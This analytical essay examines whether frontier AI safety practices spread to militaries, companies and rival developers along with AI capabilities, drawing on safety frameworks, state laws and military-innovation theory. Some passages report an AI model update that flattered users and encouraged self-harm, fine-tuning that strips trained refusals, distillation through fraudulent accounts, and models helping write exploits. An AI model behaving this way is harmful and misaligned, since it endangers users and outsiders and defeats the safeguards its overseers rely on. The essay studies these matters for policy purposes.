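# Whether frontier AI safety practices spread with AI capabilities to the organisations that adopt them

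## Which safety practices, which adopters, and what it means for a practice to travel

Frontier AI safety practices are the tests, rules and technical safeguards that developers of the most capable AI models use to try to prevent accidents, misuse and harm to outsiders. A few laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, worked out most of these practices for models they had built and ran on their own computers. Companies, armed forces and governments that did not build these models now use them, or systems derived from them. The safety practices may not reach these users along with the capabilities.

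Suppose a laboratory tests whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, trains it to refuse such requests, and sells access under a policy that lists forbidden uses. A defence ministry then gives the model to its entire workforce. Something close to this has happened in the United States. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models and 80,000 users, and had 1.5 million users by the following June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In September the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok for about 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Later that month a senior defence official said the platform had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2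 million users in one week*). The laboratories decided how to test the models and what to train them to refuse before the models reached the Pentagon, but how the workforce uses them, what it connects them to and who checks the results depend heavily on the Pentagon.

The laboratory in this story is the originator, the organisation that first creates a capability. The ministry is an adopter, an organisation that takes up a capability it did not originate. A safety practice is any routine, rule, test or technical safeguard meant to prevent accidents, misuse or harm to others.

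### Four routes from originator to adopter

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Capabilities spread by four routes, and the original developer's control over later use depends mostly on who holds which file.

A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and the adopter sends requests and receives answers over a network. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the provider can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, enforce an acceptable use policy, repair faults and withdraw the model. In an example the paper gives from April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to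 the earlier version.

How much of this control a provider has depends on the contract and the engineering. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an association of leading AI developers, acknowledges that detailed monitoring may be the wrong choice where customers handle sensitive or classified information. Owning the data centre also doesn't guarantee that a provider can see how customers use it. Apple runs its most capable model on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, under a guarantee that nobody, including Apple, stores or sees users' data.

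An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Outside researchers gain a great deal from this, since they can study a strong model without asking permission, but the originator loses nearly everything on the list above. Casper and colleagues explain that users can switch off any filter that comes with the model and can remove trained refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. The originator also cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month, and OpenAI could not withdraw or change those copies if it later regretted the release. The originator can still exercise some control before release, through its choice of training data, tests of how easily others could tamper with the model, and a trial period with restricted access.

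In distillation, an adopter trains its own "student" model on a strong "teacher" model's answers to a large number of questions, without receiving any file. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, gives one example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba. Distillation is legal and common, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing products in their terms of service.

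An originator can hinder distillation only while the adopter is still collecting answers from its model, because it cannot alter answers the adopter has already saved. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It responded with software that recognises the pattern of such requests, stricter identity checks and information sharing with other laboratories. The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI later named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), and advised originators to also subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

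Some distillation is authorised by the original model's developer. Google and Apple (2026) announced in January that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini. An Apple executive later said in a briefing that the company had refined four of them using outputs from Gemini models (MacRumors, *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, 2026). For safety, Apple relies on its own classification of sensitive content, its own training and separate guardrail models for different languages.

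Anthropic considers it unlikely that illicitly distilled models keep the original safeguards, but it is an injured party and its announcement contains no test of such a model. The experimental evidence is more mixed. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of one teacher model, one inclined to accept a risk of harm to people to achieve an operational goal and the other inclined to avoid it. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, which were unrelated to safety, and small student models learned from the correct answers. The students were then given scenarios in which a business goal conflicted with human welfare. One student chose the harmless option 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the other. But the choice of teacher made no consistent difference on two standard tests of whether a model goes along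 with harmful requests. A general disposition can apparently pass to a student through ordinary answers, but refusals, the safeguard that a laboratory would most want to preserve, do not reliably follow. The transfer of disposition is not dependable either, because the teachers were artificial and the effect was weaker with a second family of teachers.

An adopter that wants a model's caution to carry over can do better. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, had a student model write its own answers to safety-related prompts while a teacher model, trained for safety from the start, corrected its predictions word by word. They then fine-tuned the student on mathematics, a harmless kind of change that often weakens safeguards. The success rate of attacks on the student rose by 5 percentage points, compared with nearly 12 for a model with conventional safety training.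 The models were small, and the method requires access to the teacher's internal probabilities and a developer who cares whether the student is safe.

Independent rebuilding is the route that gives the originator the least influence over the adopter. The adopter gathers its own data, chips and engineers and trains a comparable model, perhaps knowing only that such a model is possible and whatever the originator has published. The originator has no contract with the adopter, no account to close and no file to trace, so it can influence the adopter only by example. Cases of purely independent rebuilding are hard to identify. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model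 design. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, so a company that distils must also do a good deal of development itself. A company can therefore use several routes to make one product, and may have agreed to the originator's terms for only part of it.

### The practices, sorted two ways

*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), an early official inventory from the UK government, grouped safety practices under nine headings. Most large developers have since combined their practices in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on testing the strongest models for severe risks and on what the developer will do if it finds them. Six practices recur in these documents.

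| Practice | What it involves | Where it sits | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Checking whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or act dangerously on its own, against thresholds set beforehand | Organisation | Others |
| Trained refusals | Training a model on examples and feedback until it declines harmful requests | Product | Others |
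| Usage policies | Rules on who may use a model and for what | Organisation | Others |
| Monitoring | Software flags suspicious requests and answers; staff review them and close accounts | Organisation | Others |
| Security of weights | Guarding the model file against theft and leaks | Organisation | The developer, and others |
| Staged release | Giving a model to small, closely watched groups before the public | Organisation | Others |

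An adopter gets a safety practice without extra effort only if it is built into the product. Five of the six practices are work that people in a laboratory do, such as designing tests, reading flagged conversations, or deciding that a release should wait. An adopter who downloads a model gets its refusals but none of the other practices. Monitoring is a borderline case because much of it is software, but that software runs on the provider's computers and is of little use unless someone acts on its alarms.

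The other way to sort the practices is by motive. A selfish adopter has reason to want a practice that protects the user, because the adopter itself gets most of the benefit. Protecting others requires the adopter to give up time, money or freedom of action for people who may never know about it. Most of the practices in the table are of this second kind. The motives can overlap, since a company that prevents misuse also avoids lawsuits and bad publicity.

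All four combinations exist. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, may come with a setting that makes it ask for human approval before it runs code. That safeguard is part of the product, and it usually protects the user, whose files were at risk. A model's refusal to help make a pathogen more dangerous is also part of the product, but it protects strangers. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo this refusal.

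Of the practices kept in the organisation, guarding the weights most clearly serves whoever follows it. An adopter that has fine-tuned a model on its own confidential records has good reason to keep the weights safe, whatever it thinks of AI risk in general. Outsiders benefit too, since a thief could strip the model of its safeguards. By contrast, when an organisation tests a model for help with biological weapons and holds it back if the results are bad, it bears the whole burden while nearly all the benefit goes to other people.

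### Degrees of travel

Saying that a practice "travelled" can mean at least four things, each more demanding than the last. It can mean that the adopter received the practice, kept it, followed it under pressure, or got the same protection from it.

An organisation can receive a safety practice without keeping it. Receipt is easy to observe, for example when a laboratory publishes its testing method, a contract includes a usage policy, or a downloaded model is already trained to refuse harmful requests. But Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable the safeguards they came with.

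Following a practice under pressure means sticking to it even when that puts the organisation at a disadvantage, such as during a war or when a competitor is about to launch. The UK government's inventory includes preparations to pause development or deployment when a model reaches a risk threshold and the agreed safeguards are not ready. A company can quickly write that rule into its policy, but nobody learns much about its commitment until a model it badly wants to sell crosses the threshold.

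The last degree is the easiest to overlook, because an adopter can do everything the originator did and still be less safe. Some developers monitor their models with "probes", small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of harmful output or deception. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a probe generally needs retraining for each new version of the model. An adopter that alters the model but keeps the old probe is still following the practice, but may have lost much of its value. Tang and Yen found something similar with safety training. They gave the same corrective training to a student of the harm-accepting teacher and to a student of the unmodified one. Both became more cautious, but the first remained less cautious than the second.

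Two organisations that run the same test need not have learned it from each other. Copying means that the adopter took the practice from the originator and would probably have done something else without that example. Independent learning means that it met the same problem, perhaps through an accident of its own, and arrived at a similar answer. A practice can also move from the adopter towards the originator. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, its system for keeping users' data private on remote servers, in 2024, before its collaboration with Google, and has since extended its rules to Google's data centres, as set out in Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*.

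A practice can also spread because the law requires it. A legislature may take a laboratory's voluntary practice and impose it on every developer, including some that never read the laboratory's policy. The practice has then travelled through the law, but a developer's compliance is evidence of the law's force and gives little evidence that the laboratory's example influenced it. By contrast, the British government published its 2023 inventory partly so that companies could share practices, and said that it was not mandating any combination of them. A company that took up a practice from that list was copying by choice. In less clear cases, dates and similarities of wording help to distinguish copying from compliance, but the best evidence is what the adopter does in places where the law does not apply.

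There are three competing views on how far the practices of frontier laboratories spread. The first is that the originating laboratories set the pattern for everyone else, partly through the frameworks they publish. The second is that adopters determine how far practices spread. This view draws on adoption-capacity theory, which considers the money and organisational ability needed to make full use of an innovation. The third is that practices need a channel of their own, such as a law, a contract, training or regular exchange between engineers.

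## The view that originators set the pattern for everyone else

People who hold the first view expect that if the most capable developers publicly commit to strict safety practices, other organisations will follow, some by imitating them and others once governments turn the practices into law. Anthropic has argued for this view at length. It published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

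Two months later Anthropic's chief executive told governments at a British summit that the company wanted to encourage a "race to the top", in which "both companies and countries build off each others' ideas" (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*). The phrase reverses "race to the bottom", in which competitors cut safeguards to get ahead. Anthropic (2026) explained its reasoning more fully when it announced the third version of its policy. It had hoped that rivals would introduce similar policies, and that these would become "voluntary industry standards or go on to inform AI laws". It had also hoped to give other companies and governments early warning. If tests showed that a model could help produce biological weapons, Anthropic would add safeguards and share its evidence with them.

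Early warning is useful only if the developer giving it is ahead of the others. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes the related point that while the strongest models stay under their developers' control, defenders with access to them have time to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. Copying, legislation and lead time could each work without the other two, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

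### Copying among developers

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that sixteen companies promised to publish such a policy at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and that four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, xAI, NVIDIA, Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had introduced the concept in 2023, so Anthropic was putting an outsider's idea into practice.

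The frameworks resemble each other closely enough to suggest a common source. Anthropic set one of its thresholds at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use biological or similar weapons. OpenAI's equivalent refers to "novice" users with a basic relevant technical background, and G42's to someone with only introductory biology experience. But the companies measure this help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, and Meta considers whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The same test result could therefore put a model over one company's threshold but not another's.

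All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, and eleven cover the security of weights. Nine define capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for holding back a release. Eight set conditions for halting development, and seven commit the developer to tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities. Companies were thus less likely to copy the parts that could produce unwelcome results or stop a project.

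Publishing a framework is also easier than implementing one. In a November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that OpenAI was still implementing its framework, but could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had got. Anthropic had implemented most of its own, according to its answers to the institute's survey. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine developers, is more critical of xAI. xAI has a framework, but the experts found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

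Anthropic's example cannot fully explain the spread, because most of the twelve companies published their policies only after the Seoul summit, where companies had promised publicly, in front of governments, to write one. The originators' influence is clearest in the content of the policies, because companies that had made this promise needed a model and the early frameworks supplied one.

### Developers a few months behind

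A common objection to the race to the top is that only careful developers adopt safety methods. If so, the organisations most likely to cause harm are the last to change. Fast followers, which build models close to the frontier within months, are a good test of this objection.

Four of the nine developers in the 2026 index had no published framework: Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, and Mistral in France. All four received an F for risk assessment, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. Mistral had the lowest overall score and the American company xAI also failed, so the divide does not follow national borders. The experts gave Alibaba credit for disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendencies to misbehave, and Z.ai for building some safety research into its products. But they attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation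 rather than the companies' own initiative.

Chinese companies have made their own commitments. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit, but seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, signed domestic safety commitments that December, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was missing from a second round and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though compliance was patchy worldwide.

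Much of the Chinese work that most resembles a frontier safety framework comes from outside the companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has state backing, and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, together with test results. The Chinese authorities have also revised their national AI Safety Governance Framework. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary, the second version covered the risks of open-source models and catastrophic harm in more depth. A third version followed in September 2026. These are guidance documents and leave much to developers' discretion.

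Chinese testing is harder for outsiders to use than a report published with a model. CAICT, a state-linked research academy, evaluated fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine medium risk. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT anonymised most of the results it published, so a company choosing a model usually cannot look up that model's results.

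Accounts also differ on what worries Chinese regulators. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026), thinks Chinese rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse. More recent briefings in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* suggest this is changing. In September 2026 they covered a warning from China's AI regulator about biological risks and loss of control over AI.

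The behaviour of individual companies has begun to change too. According to The Next Web, Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. But it released the successor, GLM-5.3, in stages. Moonshot AI, which the index did not cover, went further. British and American government testers had found that its Kimi K3 model helped with offensive cyber operations and with developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. The model's safeguards did not prevent this, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026).

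In October Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reported that the company had removed cyber-related data from the training material and did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also described how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write exploits. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this account frank and unusual for a launch, but cautioned that it was a launch post and not a technical report.

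The central step in a frontier safety framework is to measure a dangerous capability and reduce it before release, and Moonshot did this for a model that anyone could soon alter. This method suits open weights better than training the model to refuse, because users can remove a refusal more easily than they can add a skill the model never learned. The method may have had less effect than it seems, however. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) describes the new model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the model probably retains whatever K3 had learned about hacking.

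It is also unclear who influenced Moonshot. The company had the example of American laboratories, but foreign governments had just tested its previous model, and the week before, China had proposed export controls on AI tools for creating malware. The objection therefore holds for published frameworks but is too strong as a description of how followers behave. It is still serious, because a single capable model without safeguards can do harm no matter how many other developers are careful.

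### From company policy to law

Legislation could solve the problem of careless developers by requiring them to adopt safety practices. Anthropic counts California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among its policy's successes, although it claims only that voluntary standards "helped to inform" them. METR's comparison of company policies with extracts from SB 53 and the EU code supports much of that claim.

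SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the EU code, signatories must sort risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. Companies were already using capability thresholds by August 2024, before either text was final.

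*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes similar duties to publish a framework in New York, along with deadlines for reporting incidents. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), says Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

| Rule | What resembles company practice | What it adds | Whom it binds | Start |
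|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A published framework with capability thresholds | A legal duty to follow the framework; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers | Large frontier developers | January 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Risk tiers based on capabilities | A requirement that tiers be measurable | Companies that sign it | 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | A published framework | Incident reports within 72 hours; fines | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | January 2027 |
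| Illinois SB 315 | Outside review of a developer's safety procedures | Compulsory annual audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | January 2027 |

The resemblance is strongest for frameworks and thresholds. It is less clear that audits began as company practice. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they made its models safe. Incident reporting has precedents in many older industries.

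California's law makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company decide much of what it promises. A developer that sets its thresholds high, or describes them vaguely, has less to comply with. As legal deadlines approached, five American developers published fuller frameworks, but the 2026 index found that even these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. Meta and xAI may have expanded their frameworks because of the deadlines, so the fuller versions are weak evidence that either company was imitating Anthropic.

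These rules reach rival developers much better than adopters in general. They apply to companies that develop frontier models, so a ministry or a bank that only uses one does not have to write a framework. Duties on companies that modify or deploy models are separate. New York's revenue threshold also exempts a small company with a very capable model, and an American state would have difficulty enforcing its law against a foreign developer whose only local presence is a downloadable file. Anthropic concedes that safety has "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level".

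### What a lead of a few months allows

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured closed models' lead by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag changes constantly; Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights a month earlier.

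Other overall estimates are similar. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average lag since January at four months, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. But estimates depend heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. One plausible reason is that developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on material resembling public tests.

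The gap appears to be wider in cybersecurity, where a lead matters most directly. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, and on attacking simulated company networks from start to finish. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on a simulated network.

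The two cyber estimates come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap widened between July and October. However, AISI had warned that its figure could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jump made in April by two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Defenders can do useful work in half a year. According to the 2026 index, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. A company that receives such findings early can fix its software before attackers have a comparable open-weight model.

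But a repair protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. The model did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. That same month, a wave of serious flaws that became known as "Black October" strained repair efforts. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described more people and money going into repairs, and expected the rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

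A few months is far too short for other kinds of preparation. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of how much its models help with biological work, and found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Legislation takes even longer. More than two years passed between Anthropic's first policy and the start of California's law. A law can still cover later models, but it will start after the model that prompted it has lost its lead.

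Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their lead may be longer than these figures suggest. The extra time helps outsiders only if developers tell them what the private models can do.

### When an originator loosens its own rules

Competition pressures originators as well as their followers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". The commitment did not depend on what other developers did.

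The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that arrangement with two lists. One contains the measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do. The other contains the more demanding measures that it thinks the whole industry needs, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." For the most advanced models, the industry list includes security strong enough to withstand the best-resourced attackers. For the same level, Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, records of all critical development work and outside review of its risk reports, but does not guarantee that the result will be safe.

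Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which no party acting alone can secure what all of them want. If one careful developer paused while others continued, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gives three further reasons in its announcement. Tests often cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so they are weak evidence for persuading others. The political climate has turned against regulation. Some of the higher safeguards may be impossible for one company, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND judged "currently not possible".

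The argument has force, especially on the last point, because a promise offers no protection if nobody can keep it. But Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the unconditional promise before that happened. Still, the new policy commits Anthropic to maintain or improve safeguards it already had in place, the stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse that it activated in May 2025 and found reasonable in cost. Anthropic also added a commitment to publish risk reports every three to six months.

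Critics doubt that Anthropic can still set an example after revising its policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" By July, the 2026 index's experts had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and that some had made a pause depend on competitors. The companies may have followed one another or responded separately to the same pressure. Either way, METR's count of eight frameworks with conditions for halting development predates Anthropic's revision by two months and now overstates how firm those conditions are.

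An appendix to the new policy sets out how Anthropic will respond to its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such a case, it will delay until it at least matches them. If a single competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

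## The view that adopters decide

The second view is that a technology's effects depend mainly on the organisations that adopt it. If this is right, Anthropic's rules on when to pause matter less than what its customers, its imitators and the users of downloadable models do. The best-developed arguments for this view come from the study of military power, where political scientists have long asked why the inventor of a weapon does not always gain the most from it.

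### Money and organisation

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that an armed force can adopt a major innovation only if it has the money to buy or build the technology and can change how it recruits, trains and operates. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. He defines an innovation as a new way of fighting, of which the new machine is only one part, so a navy can own the right ship without having adopted the innovation.

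Financial intensity is Horowitz's term for the money that adoption requires. It depends on the cost of the hardware and on whether the technology also has a civilian market. In the nineteenth century, commercial demand for fast shipping led many countries to build dense railway networks, which their armies could also use, so no country could keep a lasting advantage in railways. Stealth technology has no such market, and few states can copy it. The cost of adoption can also fall over time. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the theory predicts that more states will be able to acquire nuclear weapons as information spreads and more scientists gain experience.

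Organisational capital is an organisation's capacity to absorb change. Innovations require a lot of it when they alter what an organisation regards as its main task or threaten the standing of its leaders. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) gives the example of the US Air Force, which is dominated by fighter pilots and was hesitant to invest in drones. Horowitz expects organisations to cope better if they are young, spend heavily on research and have a broad idea of their task.

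The two requirements together predict who will adopt an innovation and who will benefit.

| Money needed | Organisational change needed | What the theory predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much | Little | Rich states adopt it and pull further ahead | Nuclear weapons |
| Much | Much | Few states adopt it; others ally with an adopter or look for countermeasures | Carrier warfare |
| Little | Much | Flexible newcomers adopt it; established organisations often do not | Suicide bombing |

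Suicide bombing, the least obvious case, costs little, but the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did. Horowitz argues that the older groups had succeeded with other methods and would have had to change too much. An innovation that requires little money and little change should spread quickly and give the first adopter little lasting benefit.

Under the theory, an inventor can lose its advantage for several reasons. The innovation may be cheap for rivals to copy. The inventor may be committed to an older way of working, as the Royal Navy was to the battleship when it invented the aircraft carrier. The invention may also make the inventor's own equipment obsolete. Britain's HMS Dreadnought so outclassed earlier battleships that Germany, which had no large old fleet to replace, could gain on Britain after a period of inferiority.

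An adopter may not need an inventor's head start. By the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and direct armies quickly.

One weakness of the theory is that organisational capacity is hard to measure before an organisation tries to adopt something. Anyone can explain a failure afterwards by saying the capacity was missing. Horowitz acknowledges this danger of circular reasoning in related arguments about military culture. An organisation's age and research spending are better indicators because an analyst can check them in advance.

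### Being first to use an invention well

Andrew Krepinevich, an American strategy analyst and former soldier, puts more weight on timing in his book *The Origins of Victory* (2023). He studies innovations that make existing weapons or doctrine obsolete, and the advantage of being the first armed force to exploit them. Overy (2024) reports in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage* that Krepinevich thinks success depends above all on original thinkers and a clear concept of how to fight. The advantage of being first is temporary because rivals soon imitate whatever works.

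Krepinevich's examples are British battleships, German tank and air warfare, American carriers and American precision weapons. Overy, a historian, finds this history less clear-cut than Krepinevich does. For instance, the new battleships reinforced Britain's naval dominance, but the battle of Jutland in 1916 was indecisive. Overy says a country also had to supply the new technology in large numbers.

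Horowitz and Krepinevich agree that invention alone brings little advantage. Krepinevich's account suggests that rivals mostly copy what helps them win. If so, they will probably not copy practices that protect bystanders.

### Technologies with many uses

A carrier or a tank has a fairly narrow purpose. AI is closer to electricity, which economists call a general-purpose technology. These technologies keep improving, have many uses across industries, and bring their largest benefits only after other technologies and working methods have changed around them. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and much more by giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the factory. About half a century passed between the first industrial dynamos in the 1870s and the full effect on manufacturing productivity.

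In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) apply this idea to armed forces. They expect a general-purpose technology to improve many military activities and raise the output of the industries that supply the military, with both effects taking decades. They also expect it to favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry, because most of the engineers and improvements are there.

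Their main evidence is a comparison of Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. The Russian military tried hard to electrify. It sponsored research, trained scientists and had advanced electric mines. But Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own, and when war cut off imports, its factories could not make the missing parts. The Russian army was so short of communications equipment and trained operators that German forces could learn its marching orders before the battle of Tannenberg, where they captured 100,000 men.

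Ding and Dafoe used submarines, a narrower technology of the same period, to test whether Russia failed simply because it was poorer or its officers more conservative. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, which suggests that its weak electrical industry had a separate effect. The comparison is imperfect because Russian submarines depended on German engines, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one case cannot establish a general rule.

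Ding and Dafoe argue that an armed force that buys one dynamo has not adopted electricity. The same standard is useful for safety practices, because an adopter can receive a model and its test results without having anyone who can judge whether the tests fit how it will use the model. Horowitz similarly wrote that armed forces would need trained people to check the quality and reliability of their AI.

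### Commercial AI in armed forces since 2018

In 2018 Horowitz argued that military AI would spread quickly, and give the first adopter a small advantage, if armed forces could use much the same AI as companies. If the most important military uses, such as coordinating a battle, had no civilian counterpart, they would be harder to copy and the first adopter would gain more.

He also separated the cost of creating AI from the cost of using it. Training an advanced system may take computing power that only the richest companies and countries can afford. Once trained, the system is software that takes far less computing power to run.

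Ding and Dafoe disagreed with the suggestion in the first scenario that commercial AI would even out differences between armed forces. They argued that easy access would not help a country that lacked the engineers to adapt the technology to hundreds of military tasks. They wrote that if AI followed electricity's timetable, its most important military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s.

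Access has spread the way Horowitz's commercial scenario predicted. The Pentagon built GenAI.mil around models that companies had developed for general use, and launched it 54 days after the order. The think tank CNAS (2026) reported that after about six months more than 42% of the defence workforce were using the platform, and that users had built 100,000 custom AI agents with simple tools. The report's writer worked for Google's public-sector business, one of the suppliers. The figures count users but do not measure how much their work has changed.

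Deeper use has been slower. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as a case study. According to GovAI's summary, AI plays a growing role in intelligence analysis and decision support, but wider use could be harder, especially in physical systems. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) likewise attributes the American difficulty to institutions rather than technology.

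The country that builds the strongest models does not necessarily use them most. In Fortune (2026), the former head of Project Maven, the Pentagon's early programme for analysing drone video, cited Stanford AI Index figures that ranked the United States 24th in AI use. Adoption was 28% in the United States, compared with 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz worried that American companies would lead in breakthroughs while their government lagged in using them.

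Neither side was wholly right. Armed forces can obtain commercial models quickly, but making full use of them still takes organisational work. The 2050s estimate now looks too cautious, though, because it relies on the pace of electrification. Unlike a dynamo, AI can help an organisation make the changes needed to use it. For example, staff without programming skills can now build their own AI tools. Ding and Dafoe themselves noted some evidence that newer general-purpose technologies pay off sooner than older ones.

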